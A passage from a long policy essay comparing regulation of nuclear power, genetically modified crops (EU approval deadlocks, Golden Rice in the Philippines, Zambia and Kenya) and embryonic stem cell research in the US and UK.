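| Japan shuts down its reactors | 1,280 deaths in 21 cities over four years, perhaps 4,500 nationwide | The same |
| Countries build fewer reactors after Chernobyl | 318 million years of life, probably far too high | Chernobyl: 4,000 to 16,000 |

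On these figures, Germany's closures took one to three years to kill as many people as the Fukushima accident and evacuation combined. Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher electricity prices in Japan killed more people than the accident did. That conclusion depends on the national estimate, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities they studied are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation.

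If each of Chernobyl's 16,000 deaths came 20 years early, the total loss was 320,000 years of life, about a thousandth of the estimated loss from missing reactors. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the true loss would still exceed the harm from the accident.

These comparisons give a sense of scale, but they do not show whether a closure was a mistake. Closing a German reactor could not save anyone in Fukushima, so the relevant figure is how many people future accidents in Germany would have killed.

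### Renewables and efficiency

Opponents of nuclear power often argue that wind, solar and energy saving could have filled the gap. Only renewables that Germany built because of the reactor closures support this argument, since a wind farm that replaces a reactor cannot also replace a coal plant. Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 52 to 112 gigawatts, but most of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

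The phase-out may itself have led to a fair amount of extra renewable power. After deciding on it, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues took this to mean up to 30 TWh of extra output by 2017, which would cover more than half of the nuclear power lost that year. Deschenes's *Out of phase* (2022), which describes results up to 2019, allows for faster investment in renewables and still finds that coal and imports filled most of the gap.

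The reply is stronger as advice about what to build now. CAN EECCA's *Nuclear Renaissance or Nuclear Mirage?* (2026), from a network of climate campaigners, argues that new Western reactors take 15 to 20 years to build and produce power at several times the cost of wind or solar. Those are good reasons to hesitate before ordering a new reactor, but not to close a working one. The argument also applies poorly to the years just after Chernobyl, when wind and solar were too expensive to replace hundreds of reactors.

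Japan tested energy saving on a large scale. Households did use less electricity, but some did so by heating their homes less, which is how the higher prices killed people. Better insulation would have kept these households warm on less power, but a country can't insulate its houses in 14 months.

### Cost and weak demand

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) describes the accident as just one factor in the industry's troubles. High costs and weak demand had stopped American utilities from proposing new reactors years before Chernobyl.

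This seriously weakens the estimate of missing reactors. Makarin and colleagues extended the earlier growth trend and concluded that the United States ended up with 173 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. But utilities had ordered the reactors that opened there in the early 1980s long before. With no new orders, growth was bound to stop once builders finished them. The United States accounts for 141 million of the 318 million lost years of life, so a large part of the total probably has little to do with Chernobyl.

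Chernobyl may still explain part of the slowdown in nuclear construction. An earlier paper, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. An accident could delay plants already under construction, even if there were no new orders to cancel. The slowdown was also sharper in democracies, where frightened voters have more influence, but these were mostly rich countries that may have needed fewer new power plants anyway.

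The objection barely applies to the German and Japanese studies, because the utilities there had already paid for their reactors. German nuclear plants cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, and the closures reduced their operators' profits by $1.6 billion a year.

### Accidents, waste and weapons

All three studies may undercount the benefits of having fewer reactors. Makarin and colleagues say they could not quantify the meltdowns avoided. The German study did consider accidents and waste, and found that even the largest estimates of the savings were far below $12 billion a year. The advocacy group ACSH, summarising the study, gives a range of $0.2 billion to $2 billion.

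The closures would have saved lives overall only if accidents were far more common than engineers estimate. An accident that killed 16,000 people would have to strike one of Germany's ten closed reactors every 15 years to match 1,100 deaths a year from pollution, or every 30 years to match the lower figure of 540. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimated chance of core damage of 1 in 20,000 a year for older American reactors. At that rate, ten reactors would average one such accident every 2,000 years, and most of these accidents would release much less radiation than Chernobyl did. Even if the true chance were ten times higher, the closures would still have caused more deaths than they prevented.

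Besides killing people, nuclear accidents are expensive. Emergency work and decontamination after Chernobyl cost about $68 billion, and Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on the accident in 1991. If a German accident cost €300 billion, preventing one every century would be worth €3 billion a year, which is at the low end of published estimates of what the closures cost. One accident a century is about twenty times the rate implied by the American estimate. Such a high rate is unlikely, but a cautious government might give it some weight.

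The risk from war is harder to include because past accident rates are a poor guide to it. Budjeryn (2026), in *Atoms for Peace and Atoms for War in Ukraine's Nuclear History*, describes how Russia created and exploited dangers at Ukraine's civilian nuclear plants after its full-scale invasion in 2022. None of the three studies measured this risk, which gives a country that fears invasion a reason to worry about its reactors.

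The studies also leave out the risk that civilian programmes help governments build nuclear weapons. Closing a reactor in Germany, which has no weapons programme, does little to reduce that risk. Building hundreds more reactors around the world could increase it, especially in countries new to nuclear technology. This is another reason not to judge nuclear power by the 318 million figure alone, since it measures only one kind of harm.

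When democracies stopped building new reactors, they also kept old ones running longer. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to other countries, and that the predicted risk of accidents rose too. Fear of reactors may therefore have left people living near older, less safe ones.

### Second thoughts by 2026

Japan has gone furthest in reversing its shutdown. The first reactor restarted in August 2015, and in February 2025 the government dropped its promise to depend on nuclear power as little as possible. It now wants reactors to supply about 20% of the country's electricity by 2040. In January 2026 the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant.

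Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, well before Fukushima. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Belgian government decided to keep two reactors open for another ten years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the law. Deschenes noted in 2022 that dependence on imported fuel was making several governments reconsider. This dependence seems to have changed more minds than the estimates of deaths from coal smoke.

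German voters were slow to regret their decision. In a 2015 survey, 81% supported the phase-out, perhaps because deaths from air pollution can't be traced to particular power plants. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake. It would be hard to undo because German operators have been dismantling their reactors, whereas Japan kept many of its idle reactors in a condition to restart.

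## Approval product by product with a political vote: genetically modified crops

Governments disagreed about whether GM crops posed any special risk that needed regulating, whereas everyone involved in nuclear regulation agreed that a reactor could hurt people. American officials decided that GM crops mostly did not and used existing laws. The EU required every new GM crop to pass a scientific review and then a vote of national governments.

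### Old laws for new crops

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among three agencies under existing laws. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) would check whether a crop could become a plant pest. The EPA would treat an insect-killing protein inside a plant as a pesticide. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle food safety, and in 1992 it announced that it would treat GM food like other food unless the new gene had changed it in some important way. No law required developers to consult the FDA before selling a new crop, but nearly all of them did.

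The idea was to judge what is in a plant and ignore how a breeder put it there. This is sensible because conventional breeding can also produce a poisonous potato. But the old laws fitted badly in places. USDA could review most early GM crops only because developers had used DNA from plant pests to make them. A company could avoid the review by not using such DNA, whatever traits its plant had.

The system failed publicly in 2000. The EPA had approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, only as animal feed, because it could not rule out that the new protein caused allergies in people. But grain elevators and mills mix maize from many farms, and campaigners found StarLink in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products. Federal scientists tested blood from 28 people who thought the maize had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. The mistake probably hurt nobody,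 but the EPA had relied on the grain trade to keep StarLink out of human food, which it could not do.

### Why Europeans took fright

Europeans did not fear GM food at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling paste made from GM tomatoes. The clearly labeled tins cost less than ordinary paste and sold well.

The next month, after years of reassuring the public about "mad cow" disease, the British government admitted that eating infected beef had probably given ten people a fatal brain disease. That autumn the first American GM soybeans reached European ports. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so shoppers who wanted to avoid them could not. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the shipments, and their demand for labels was hard to answer.

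In August 1998, Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist in Aberdeen, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the experiment in 1999 and found it too flawed to support any conclusion. By then, newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

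Apart from their distrust of officials, shoppers had a decent reason to refuse. The early crops made it easier for farmers to control weeds and insects but brought European consumers no noticeable benefit, so consumers had little reason to accept even a tiny risk.

### The moratorium and the trade dispute

The EU approved its last GM crops of the decade in 1998. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM ingredients and tracing them through the food supply. No law imposed the halt, so people call it a de facto moratorium. It lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of a GM sweetcorn.

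The halt had a stated condition for ending, which the EU met with its laws of 2003, so it was not absurd as a pause. But the condition had nothing to do with evidence of harm, so no experiment could have ended the halt sooner. By contrast, when molecular biologists paused in 1974 for about seven months, they used the time to work out which experiments needed what protection.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also found that six countries had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The EU lost because it had failed to operate its own approval procedure, which it kept after the ruling.

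### Thirteen years and no decision

An application under the 2003 law goes roughly as follows.

1. A company applies through a national authority. It submits safety studies, a method for detecting the crop in food and, for a crop that European farmers would grow, a plan for monitoring its effects on the environment.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, writes an opinion. It aims to take six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more data.
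3. The Commission drafts a decision, normally within three months.
4. A committee of officials from the member states votes on the draft.
5. If the vote settles nothing, an appeal committee votes again under the same rule.
6. If that vote settles nothing either, the Commission decides.

The votes in steps 4 and 5 require a qualified majority, currently at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents need the same majority to reject a draft.

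Suppose 16 countries with 55% of the population vote yes, 6 with 20% vote no, and 5 with 25% abstain. Neither side wins, because the yes side has enough countries but too few people, and the no side has too few of both. The committee therefore gives "no opinion", and an appeal will probably end the same way. Germany and France together hold about a third of the EU's population, so if both abstain, a few smaller countries can prevent any result. Germany often abstains when its coalition partners disagree.

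Abstaining is also politically convenient for ministers at home, because voting yes angers voters and voting no means rejecting EFSA's advice without a scientific reason. If enough ministers abstain, the Commission has to approve the crop and take the blame. In 2015 the Commission complained that this outcome, meant to be an exception, had become the norm for GM food and feed.

The deadlock mostly just delays imports, because the Commission does approve them. European farmers feed their animals about 30 million tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it GM. Applications to grow GM crops in Europe have done much worse. In 2001 Pioneer, an American seed company, applied to sell a maize called 1507, which makes a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stalks. The application came under the EU's 2001 law, which had similar stages.

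EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005 and repeated it in later reviews. The Commission did not put the maize to a vote until 2009. Officials reached no qualified majority, and the Commission took no further action. Pioneer sued, and in 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act, so ministers had to vote in February 2014. Nineteen countries opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. Under the weighted voting rules then in force, nineteen countries were not enough to reject it. The Commission was then supposed to approve the crop but did not.

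Leaving the application undecided is hard to defend as caution. The applicant had passed every scientific test, and a government that still distrusted the crop could have rejected it and given reasons that the applicant could challenge.

In 2015 the EU tried to break the deadlock by letting each country ban the cultivation of a crop that the EU had approved. A government could cite reasons such as land use or the effect on local farming, but could not claim a danger that contradicted EFSA's assessment. Seventeen countries and four regions used the new right within months. The member states still deadlocked in 2017, when the Commission put 1507 and two other types of maize to a vote, although governments that had banned cultivation at home no longer needed to block it elsewhere. Many evidently did not want other countries to grow the crops either, or did not want their voters to see them agree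 to it.

### What the crops did

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, which drew on about 900 studies and twenty years of commercial planting. It found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The committee reviewed animal feeding experiments and compared health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity, allergies and other conditions had changed in similar ways in both regions.

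The comparison between continents is crude because diets and diagnoses differ in many other ways, and it could miss a small effect. But together with the experiments, it makes a large effect very unlikely, so the European fear about eating these crops looks like a false alarm.

The most quoted figures on the benefits of GM crops come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), in which the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton from around the world. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, cut the quantity of pesticide used by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%.

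The percentage increase in profit is larger than the other changes because farm profit margins are thin. If a farmer sells a crop for 100 and spends 70 on it, the profit is 30. If yield rises by 22% and costs by 3%, about what the studies found, the profit becomes 122 − 72 = 50, an increase of two thirds.

The averages combine two quite different kinds of crop.

| Change with GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
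|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | +2%, too small to distinguish from zero |

Gains were also larger in developing countries, where farmers had been losing more of their crop to insects. American farmers who already sprayed effectively had less to gain, which helps explain why the National Academies committee found no sign that GM crops had sped up long-run growth in American yields.

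Critics have good reasons to distrust the averages. Many of the studies compare farmers who adopted GM seed with farmers who did not, and the better farmers may have adopted it first. The analysis also includes reports and conference papers that had not been peer reviewed, although leaving them out would have risked a different bias. The most troubling problem is that many studies come from the first years after adoption.

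In *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India* (2020), K. R. Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone followed India's insect-resistant GM cotton over two decades. They argued that more fertiliser and new insecticides explained much of the rise in yields that others had credited to GM seed. Insecticide use fell at first, but then one major pest became resistant, other insects multiplied, and by 2018 farmers were spending more on insecticide than before GM cotton arrived.

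The 22% and 37% figures are decent estimates of farmers' early gains, mainly from insect resistance, but poor predictions of a country's lasting gains. Even much smaller gains would mean that the EU gave up something by refusing the crops, though northern European farmers with few corn borers did not lose a fifth of their harvest.

### Weeds that survive the spray

The best-documented harm from genetically modified crops is the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds, which has little to do with eating the crops. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans survive glyphosate, a weedkiller that kills almost everything else in the field, so farmers can spray the whole field after the soybeans come up, and plough less. Occasionally a weed survives too, and its seeds inherit the resistance. American farmers sprayed glyphosate over enormous areas every year, so the resistant weeds spread. More than a dozen American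 weed species now include plants that resist glyphosate, and the National Academies committee called resistance a major agricultural problem.

Farmers responded by spraying more. Charles Benbrook (2012) estimated in *Impacts of genetically engineered crops on pesticide use in the U.S.* that between 1996 and 2011, herbicide-tolerant crops had increased herbicide use by 239 million kilograms, while insect-resistant crops had reduced insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Weight is a bad measure of harm, since glyphosate replaced some chemicals that were more harmful. But companies then sold crops that also tolerate older weedkillers, and one of those weedkillers, dicamba, drifted onto neighbouring farms and damaged millions of acres of soybeans in 2017.

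The United States dealt much better with resistant insects than with resistant weeds. From the start, the EPA required farmers who grew insect-resistant crops to plant a "refuge" of ordinary plants nearby. Insects in the refuge are not exposed to the toxin the crops produce, so they stay vulnerable to it, and when they mate with the rare resistant survivors, most of the offspring are vulnerable too. The refuges did not always work, and some farmers ignored the requirement, but resistance often developed more slowly where refuges were large. Herbicide-tolerant crops had no comparable requirement for many years, partly because no agency thought it was responsible for keeping weedkillers effective.

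The European system requires a monitoring plan, which might have helped. But herbicide tolerance does not require genetic modification, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". For decades the EU put genetically modified herbicide-tolerant plants through years of review, while conventionally bred plants with the same weakness avoided that review. Regulators who examine one product at a time can also easily miss a hazard that comes from how thousands of farmers use a crop.

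### Golden Rice and the price of delay

Golden Rice is the case people cite most often against strict GM rules. Ordinary rice grains contain no beta-carotene, the orange pigment that the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that about half of them die within a year of going blind. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced that they had made rice produce the pigment by adding genes from a daffodil and a soil bacterium. They meant to give the rice to poor farmers without a licence fee.

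No country let farmers grow Golden Rice until 2021. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the health benefits for India and, reasoning much as Pindyck did about the value of waiting, calculated what could have justified a decade's delay. They found that the delay was rational only if the Indian government believed approval would cost the country at least $199 million a year. They estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone.

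The $199 million is how large officials' worries must have been if they weighed costs and benefits as the model assumes, not a measured loss. The estimate of lost years of life depends on another assumption, that India could have grown the rice from the early 2000s.

Stone and Dominic Glover deny this in *Disembedding grain* (2017). The plants announced in 2000 made so little pigment that nobody could have relied on them for vitamin A. A version from 2005 used a maize gene in place of the daffodil one and made up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which ran the work in the Philippines, reported that the leading candidate yielded less than local rice. Indian breeders who used the same candidate got stunted plants, and found that the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's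 own genes. IRRI had to switch to another candidate, GR2E. Activists had torn up a trial plot in 2013, but Stone and Glover point out that it was only one of several.

They are right that there was no finished crop for India to approve in 2002, so the figure of 1.4 million years is much too high. But the rules may have caused part of the breeding trouble. Regulators approve each insertion of new DNA separately, and every application needs its own expensive file. Breeders therefore had to choose one candidate before they had seen many in the field. When the choice turned out badly, they had to start again with another. Ordinary rice breeders, by contrast, test hundreds of lines outdoors and discard most of them.

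The wait for Philippine permits is easier to measure. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals' *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038* (2024), the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, applied for field trials of GR2E on 28 February 2017 and got its permit on 20 May 2019. The government approved commercial growing in July 2021, so a working crop took nearly four and a half years to approve, including the time for trials. That is a serious delay, but much shorter than twenty years.

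### A permit and a missing councillor

In October 2022 MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, joined Greenpeace and others in petitioning the Supreme Court over Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant. They sought a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court issued the writ and sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the rice's commercial permit on 17 April 2024.

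The permit was overturned because of the membership of PhilRice's biosafety committee in Isabela province. Philippine rules from 2016 required applicants for field trials to set up such a committee and include an elected local official. The committee had none when PhilRice applied in 2017. PhilRice asked to add one on 28 May 2019, eight days after the government issued the permit.

One of the original members, Beatriz Acob, held a seat on a village council at the time, but the judges refused to count her because the application listed her as president of a federation of rural clubs. They held that "mere substantial compliance" was not enough when the possible harm was so uncertain. They also reasoned that a commercial permit could not be valid without a valid field trial permit.

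The requirement is reasonable. Local people should have a say in an experiment next door, and an official who was never told to represent them may not do so. But cancelling a finished crop for failing to meet it seems disproportionate, because the trials were over and the committee had included a local official while they were running. The judges could have ordered a new consultation.

They also relied on the precautionary principle, which they said must decide cases where there is no "full scientific certainty" about effects on the environment. Science never provides full certainty, so a court that took this literally could never approve anything. Greenpeace (2024) welcomed the decision as "a monumental win for Filipino farmers" and said it had "essentially put a moratorium" on the crops.

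In August 2024 the Court of Appeals modified its ruling but, the Inquirer reported, kept the ban on growing the two crops commercially. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), citing a USDA assessment, reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case that December and that the ban had also stopped government projects to support the crops.

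Filipino farmers meanwhile grew 741,000 hectares of GM maize. That outcome is likely to disappoint both people who think genetic modification is dangerous in itself and people who wanted the approved crop to be one that helps malnourished children.

In April 2026 the government approved another GM rice for planting. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from a group that promotes biotechnology, describes it as high in iron and zinc, which should reduce anaemia and stunted growth. MASIPAG wants the approval suspended. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) quotes one of its officers warning that corporate seeds will replace traditional ones and trap small farmers in debt. That warning doesn't fit this rice well, because PhilRice and IRRI, which developed it, are not companies. MASIPAG argues more convincingly that children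 lack iron and zinc mainly because their parents are poor, though more nutritious rice may still help families that cannot afford meat this year.

Both sides now act as though the courts will decide whether these crops succeed or fail. In autumn 2026, ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, an industry association, held a two-day event, with a visit to a seed plant, for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court.

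### Zambia and Kenya

European rules also influenced governments that had no vote on them. In 2002 drought and bad harvests left nearly three million Zambians needing food aid. The United States offered maize, some of it GM. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it and called it poison. Neighbouring countries with the same shortage accepted GM maize once it was milled and farmers could no longer plant it. Zambia refused even the milled maize, after a group of its scientists toured the United States, South Africa and Europe to study the question.

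Zambian officials worried about health because many Zambian families, unlike Americans, ate maize at almost every meal. They also feared that GM maize would spread into local fields and that farmers would then lose their customers in Europe. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European governments, charities and importers did much to turn African governments against GM crops, although African farmers had far more to gain from better seed than European farmers.

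Zambia is good evidence that European rules could influence a decision thousands of miles away. The evidence that the refusal killed many people is much weaker, because the World Food Programme, the United Nations agency that delivers food aid, found other grain for Zambia, and there is no reliable count of people who died because the replacement grain came late. The fear of losing exports was also partly rational. If customers will pay more for food that is certainly not GM, a country can lose money by growing GM crops even if they are safe.

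Kenya's ban on GM imports is harder to excuse. It began in November 2012, soon after the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a paper with photographs of rats that had been fed GM maize and had large tumours. The experiment used small groups of a breed that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted the paper a year later. Kenya kept the ban until October 2022. South Africa, which also exports food to Europe, had been growing GM crops since the late 1990s, so European influence alone did not determine whether African countries accepted them.

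### Gene editing and the 2026 law

The EU's 2001 law defined GM organisms by how scientists made them and exempted older methods with a long record of safe use. In one of these methods, breeders bombard seeds with radiation or soak them in chemicals to cause random mutations, then keep any plants that turn out well. Gene editing lets a breeder change a chosen spot in the DNA, sometimes by a single letter. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing.

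The court may well have read the law correctly, but the result was strange. Breeders needed GM approval to sell seeds with one known change, but not seeds with thousands of unknown changes made by radiation. The ruling was also hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can show whether a plant was edited if the same DNA could have arisen naturally.

National governments asked the Commission for a study, which concluded in 2021 that the old law was "not fit for the purpose" of regulating some of these plants. The Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and the Parliament and the member states adopted it on 17 June 2026. The new law creates two categories.

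| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with limited changes that nature or a conventional breeder could also have produced | Other plants made by the techniques that the law covers |
| Before sale | A check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation, as for GM crops |
| Labels | On seed only | On seed and food |
| May a country ban cultivation? | Not under the GM opt-out | Yes |

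A plant edited to tolerate a herbicide or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. This rule at least depends on what the plant does, and it reflects the trouble with resistant weeds. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), organic farmers may use neither category, though unavoidable traces will not count against them.

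The check for category 1 is designed to be quick. EFSA has 30 working days to state whether a plant qualifies, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision. More important, the member states' vote on that decision is only advisory. The Commission must take their opinion seriously but can go ahead without a qualified majority, so abstentions cannot hold up a category 1 plant as they did maize 1507.

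The law also lets the Commission revise the criteria for category 1 as scientists learn more about what happens in nature, provided it publishes its evidence and neither the Parliament nor the member states object. Between three and seven years after the first decision, the Commission must report on how the whole law is working, and it must evaluate the law a few years later.

The new rules came into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission will apply them only from 17 July 2028, a week short of ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GM rules. By comparison, NIH, which could change its guidelines without a new law, took 18 months to act on the evidence about *E. coli*, and people thought that was slow.

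The new law does not cover crops that carry genes from species they could not breed with. These crops stay under the existing GM rules because they might bear specific risks, and because the EU sees "no indication" that those rules need to change. The existing rules therefore still apply to nearly all the crops that the National Academies committee examined. They also apply to Golden Rice, which has genes from maize and a bacterium, and to maize 1507, which would still need the vote that it never won.

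## Withholding money or issuing licences: embryonic stem cells

Many opponents of embryonic stem cell research believe that destroying an embryo kills a human being, a belief that no safety test can disprove. Politicians in the United States and the United Kingdom dealt with this belief differently. The US government withheld funding from some of the research and left private laboratories largely alone. The UK made it a crime to do any research on human embryos without a licence from a regulator.

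### What each country allowed

The Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress has attached to an annual spending bill every year since 1996, forbids the use of federal money to create human embryos for research or to fund research that destroys them. Unlike NIH's earlier grant conditions for recombinant DNA, which set out how to do an experiment safely, it denies some experiments federal funding altogether.

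James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin therefore used money from a company, Geron, when he isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Government lawyers then decided that the cells were not embryos, so NIH could pay for work on cells that others had derived privately. NIH invited applications in 2000, but George W. Bush became president before it awarded any grants.

In August 2001 Bush agreed to fund research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory. He set the cut-off date on moral grounds, because the embryos used to make those lines had already been destroyed and money limited to them gave nobody a reason to destroy more. Scientists saw the decision as a restriction because they had expected NIH's more generous plan to go ahead, but the decision also produced the first federal grants for this research.

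Britain started earlier, after the first "test-tube baby" was born there in 1978. The government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. Its 1984 report led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, calls the authority the first regulator of its kind in the world.

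A British scientist who wants to use embryos must apply to the HFEA for a project licence, show that the work serves a purpose listed in the law and explain why the work requires embryos. The HFEA inspects the laboratory and can suspend or withdraw the licence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, explains that no licence can allow an embryo to develop beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a faint line that marks where the body will form. Until about the time it appears, an embryo can still split into twins.

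The original list of permitted research purposes mostly concerned fertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. In the winter of 2000–01 Parliament added research into serious diseases generally, which let scientists derive stem cells. This did not require a new Act, because ministers could extend the list through regulations if both houses approved them.

| | United States, 2001–2009 | United Kingdom, from 2001 |
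|---|---|---|
| Deriving a new line from an embryo | No federal money; legal with other money in most states | Legal with a licence |
| Research on existing lines | Federal money for lines from before August 2001; other money for any line | Legal |
| Growing an embryo past 14 days | No federal ban | A crime |
| Cloning a baby | No federal law against it | A crime |
| Monitoring | NIH checks its own grants | HFEA licenses and inspects every embryo project |

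An American scientist with a rich donor therefore had more freedom than any British scientist, while an American who depended on NIH funding had much less.

### Fear of cloning and respect for embryos

The Dickey-Wicker amendment came from people who objected to experiments on embryos whatever the experiments led to. Fear of cloning cannot explain it, because it was already law when Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, more than a year before Thomson's discovery. Dolly made human cloning look possible, and President Clinton barred federal money for it within two weeks of the announcement. Bush's speech in 2001 mentioned the human hatcheries of *Brave New World*.

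Britain had a clearer episode of fear-driven regulation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, because they were not created by fertilisation. An Italian doctor was then promising to clone babies, and in under three weeks Parliament banned putting a cloned embryo in a womb. A higher court soon reversed the ruling. The hurried law did little harm because the HFEA could still license cloning for research, as it first did in 2004. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted to ban cloning for both reproduction and research, but the Senate never agreed, and Congress has still not outlawed either.

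British scientists have cloned embryos under licence, but nobody has shown that a cloned child exists anywhere. This is decent evidence against the fear that research would lead to cloned children, at least quickly, though it may partly reflect how hard cloning is.

The objection to destroying embryos cannot be tested in the same way. Suppose a research programme destroys 1,000 embryos and eventually saves 100 lives. If an embryo counts for nothing, the gain is 100 lives. If it counts as much as a patient, the programme loses 900 more lives than it saves. If it counts for a tenth of a patient, the losses equal the gains. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about the programme, because no experiment measures how much an embryo counts. Many opponents would refuse to do the calculation at all, since they think it wrong to kill one person to save two.

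Supporters often reply that the embryos are left over from fertility treatment and clinics would otherwise throw them away. Opponents answer that doctors may not experiment on a dying patient just because the patient will die anyway. Not all opponents argue from religion, and The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* (2012) addresses the claim that opposition is simply "a matter of religious ideology". One secular argument is that every adult was once an embryo, with no obvious point in between at which a thing became a person. A weakness of this argument is that gradual changes can still matter a great deal.

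Evidence can still expose factual mistakes in a rule with a moral purpose. Bush said that more than 60 stem cell lines existed, but the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* puts the number that federal money could support at 21. Scientists had also grown most of those lines on mouse cells, which made them poor material for treating people. Bush's compromise depended on having enough good lines, so it was worse than he thought, even by his own standards.

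### How far did American research fall behind?

The most careful estimate comes from *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012). Other countries were catching up with the United States in most sciences anyway, so a simple count of American papers could not isolate the policy's effect. The estimate required a comparison with a similar field that the policy did not cover.

Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields took off after American breakthroughs in 1998, and scientists thought them about equally important. Laboratories rarely used both methods, so few researchers could easily move from one to the other. Furman and colleagues took 16 founding articles on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then separately counted the American and foreign papers that later cited them.

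To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose Americans and foreigners each published 100 papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference before 2001. Afterwards, each group publishes 200 a year on RNA interference, and foreigners also publish 200 on stem cells. We would then expect Americans to publish 200 on stem cells too. If they publish only 118, the shortfall is 41%.

That is the average shortfall they found for 2002 to 2007, but it changed a lot over time.

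| Period | American shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

American output was lowest in 2003, at 40% of the expected level. By 2007 the researchers could no longer distinguish actual from expected output.

Bush's policy can hardly have halved output in 2001, because he announced it in August and a paper usually appears six months to a year after a project starts. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists. This is plausible, since the new administration had put NIH's grants on hold, but the estimate would then cover the effects of the whole political dispute as well as the funding rule.

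Furman and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used ordinary articles from the same journals as the comparison group. When they used research on animal and adult stem cells instead, Americans clearly fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch to those cells. But switching should have made the gap look larger, since it would add American papers to the comparison group. Perhaps the dispute discouraged all American stem cell research, or perhaps the main estimate is somewhat too high because Americans were unusually strong in RNA interference. The initial setback is probably real, since it appears in every comparison, but the 59% estimate is less certain.

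Aaron Levine (2008) made a similar comparison for individual countries, setting each one's share of the papers citing Thomson's 1998 article against its share of those citing the founding article on RNA interference. The United States had less than its expected share of stem cell research, while countries with supportive policies, including Britain, Israel and Singapore, had more. Shares have to add up to 100%, so an American decline would by itself raise other countries' shares. Still, British scientists evidently did well while applying for licences.

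### Donors, foreign partners and California

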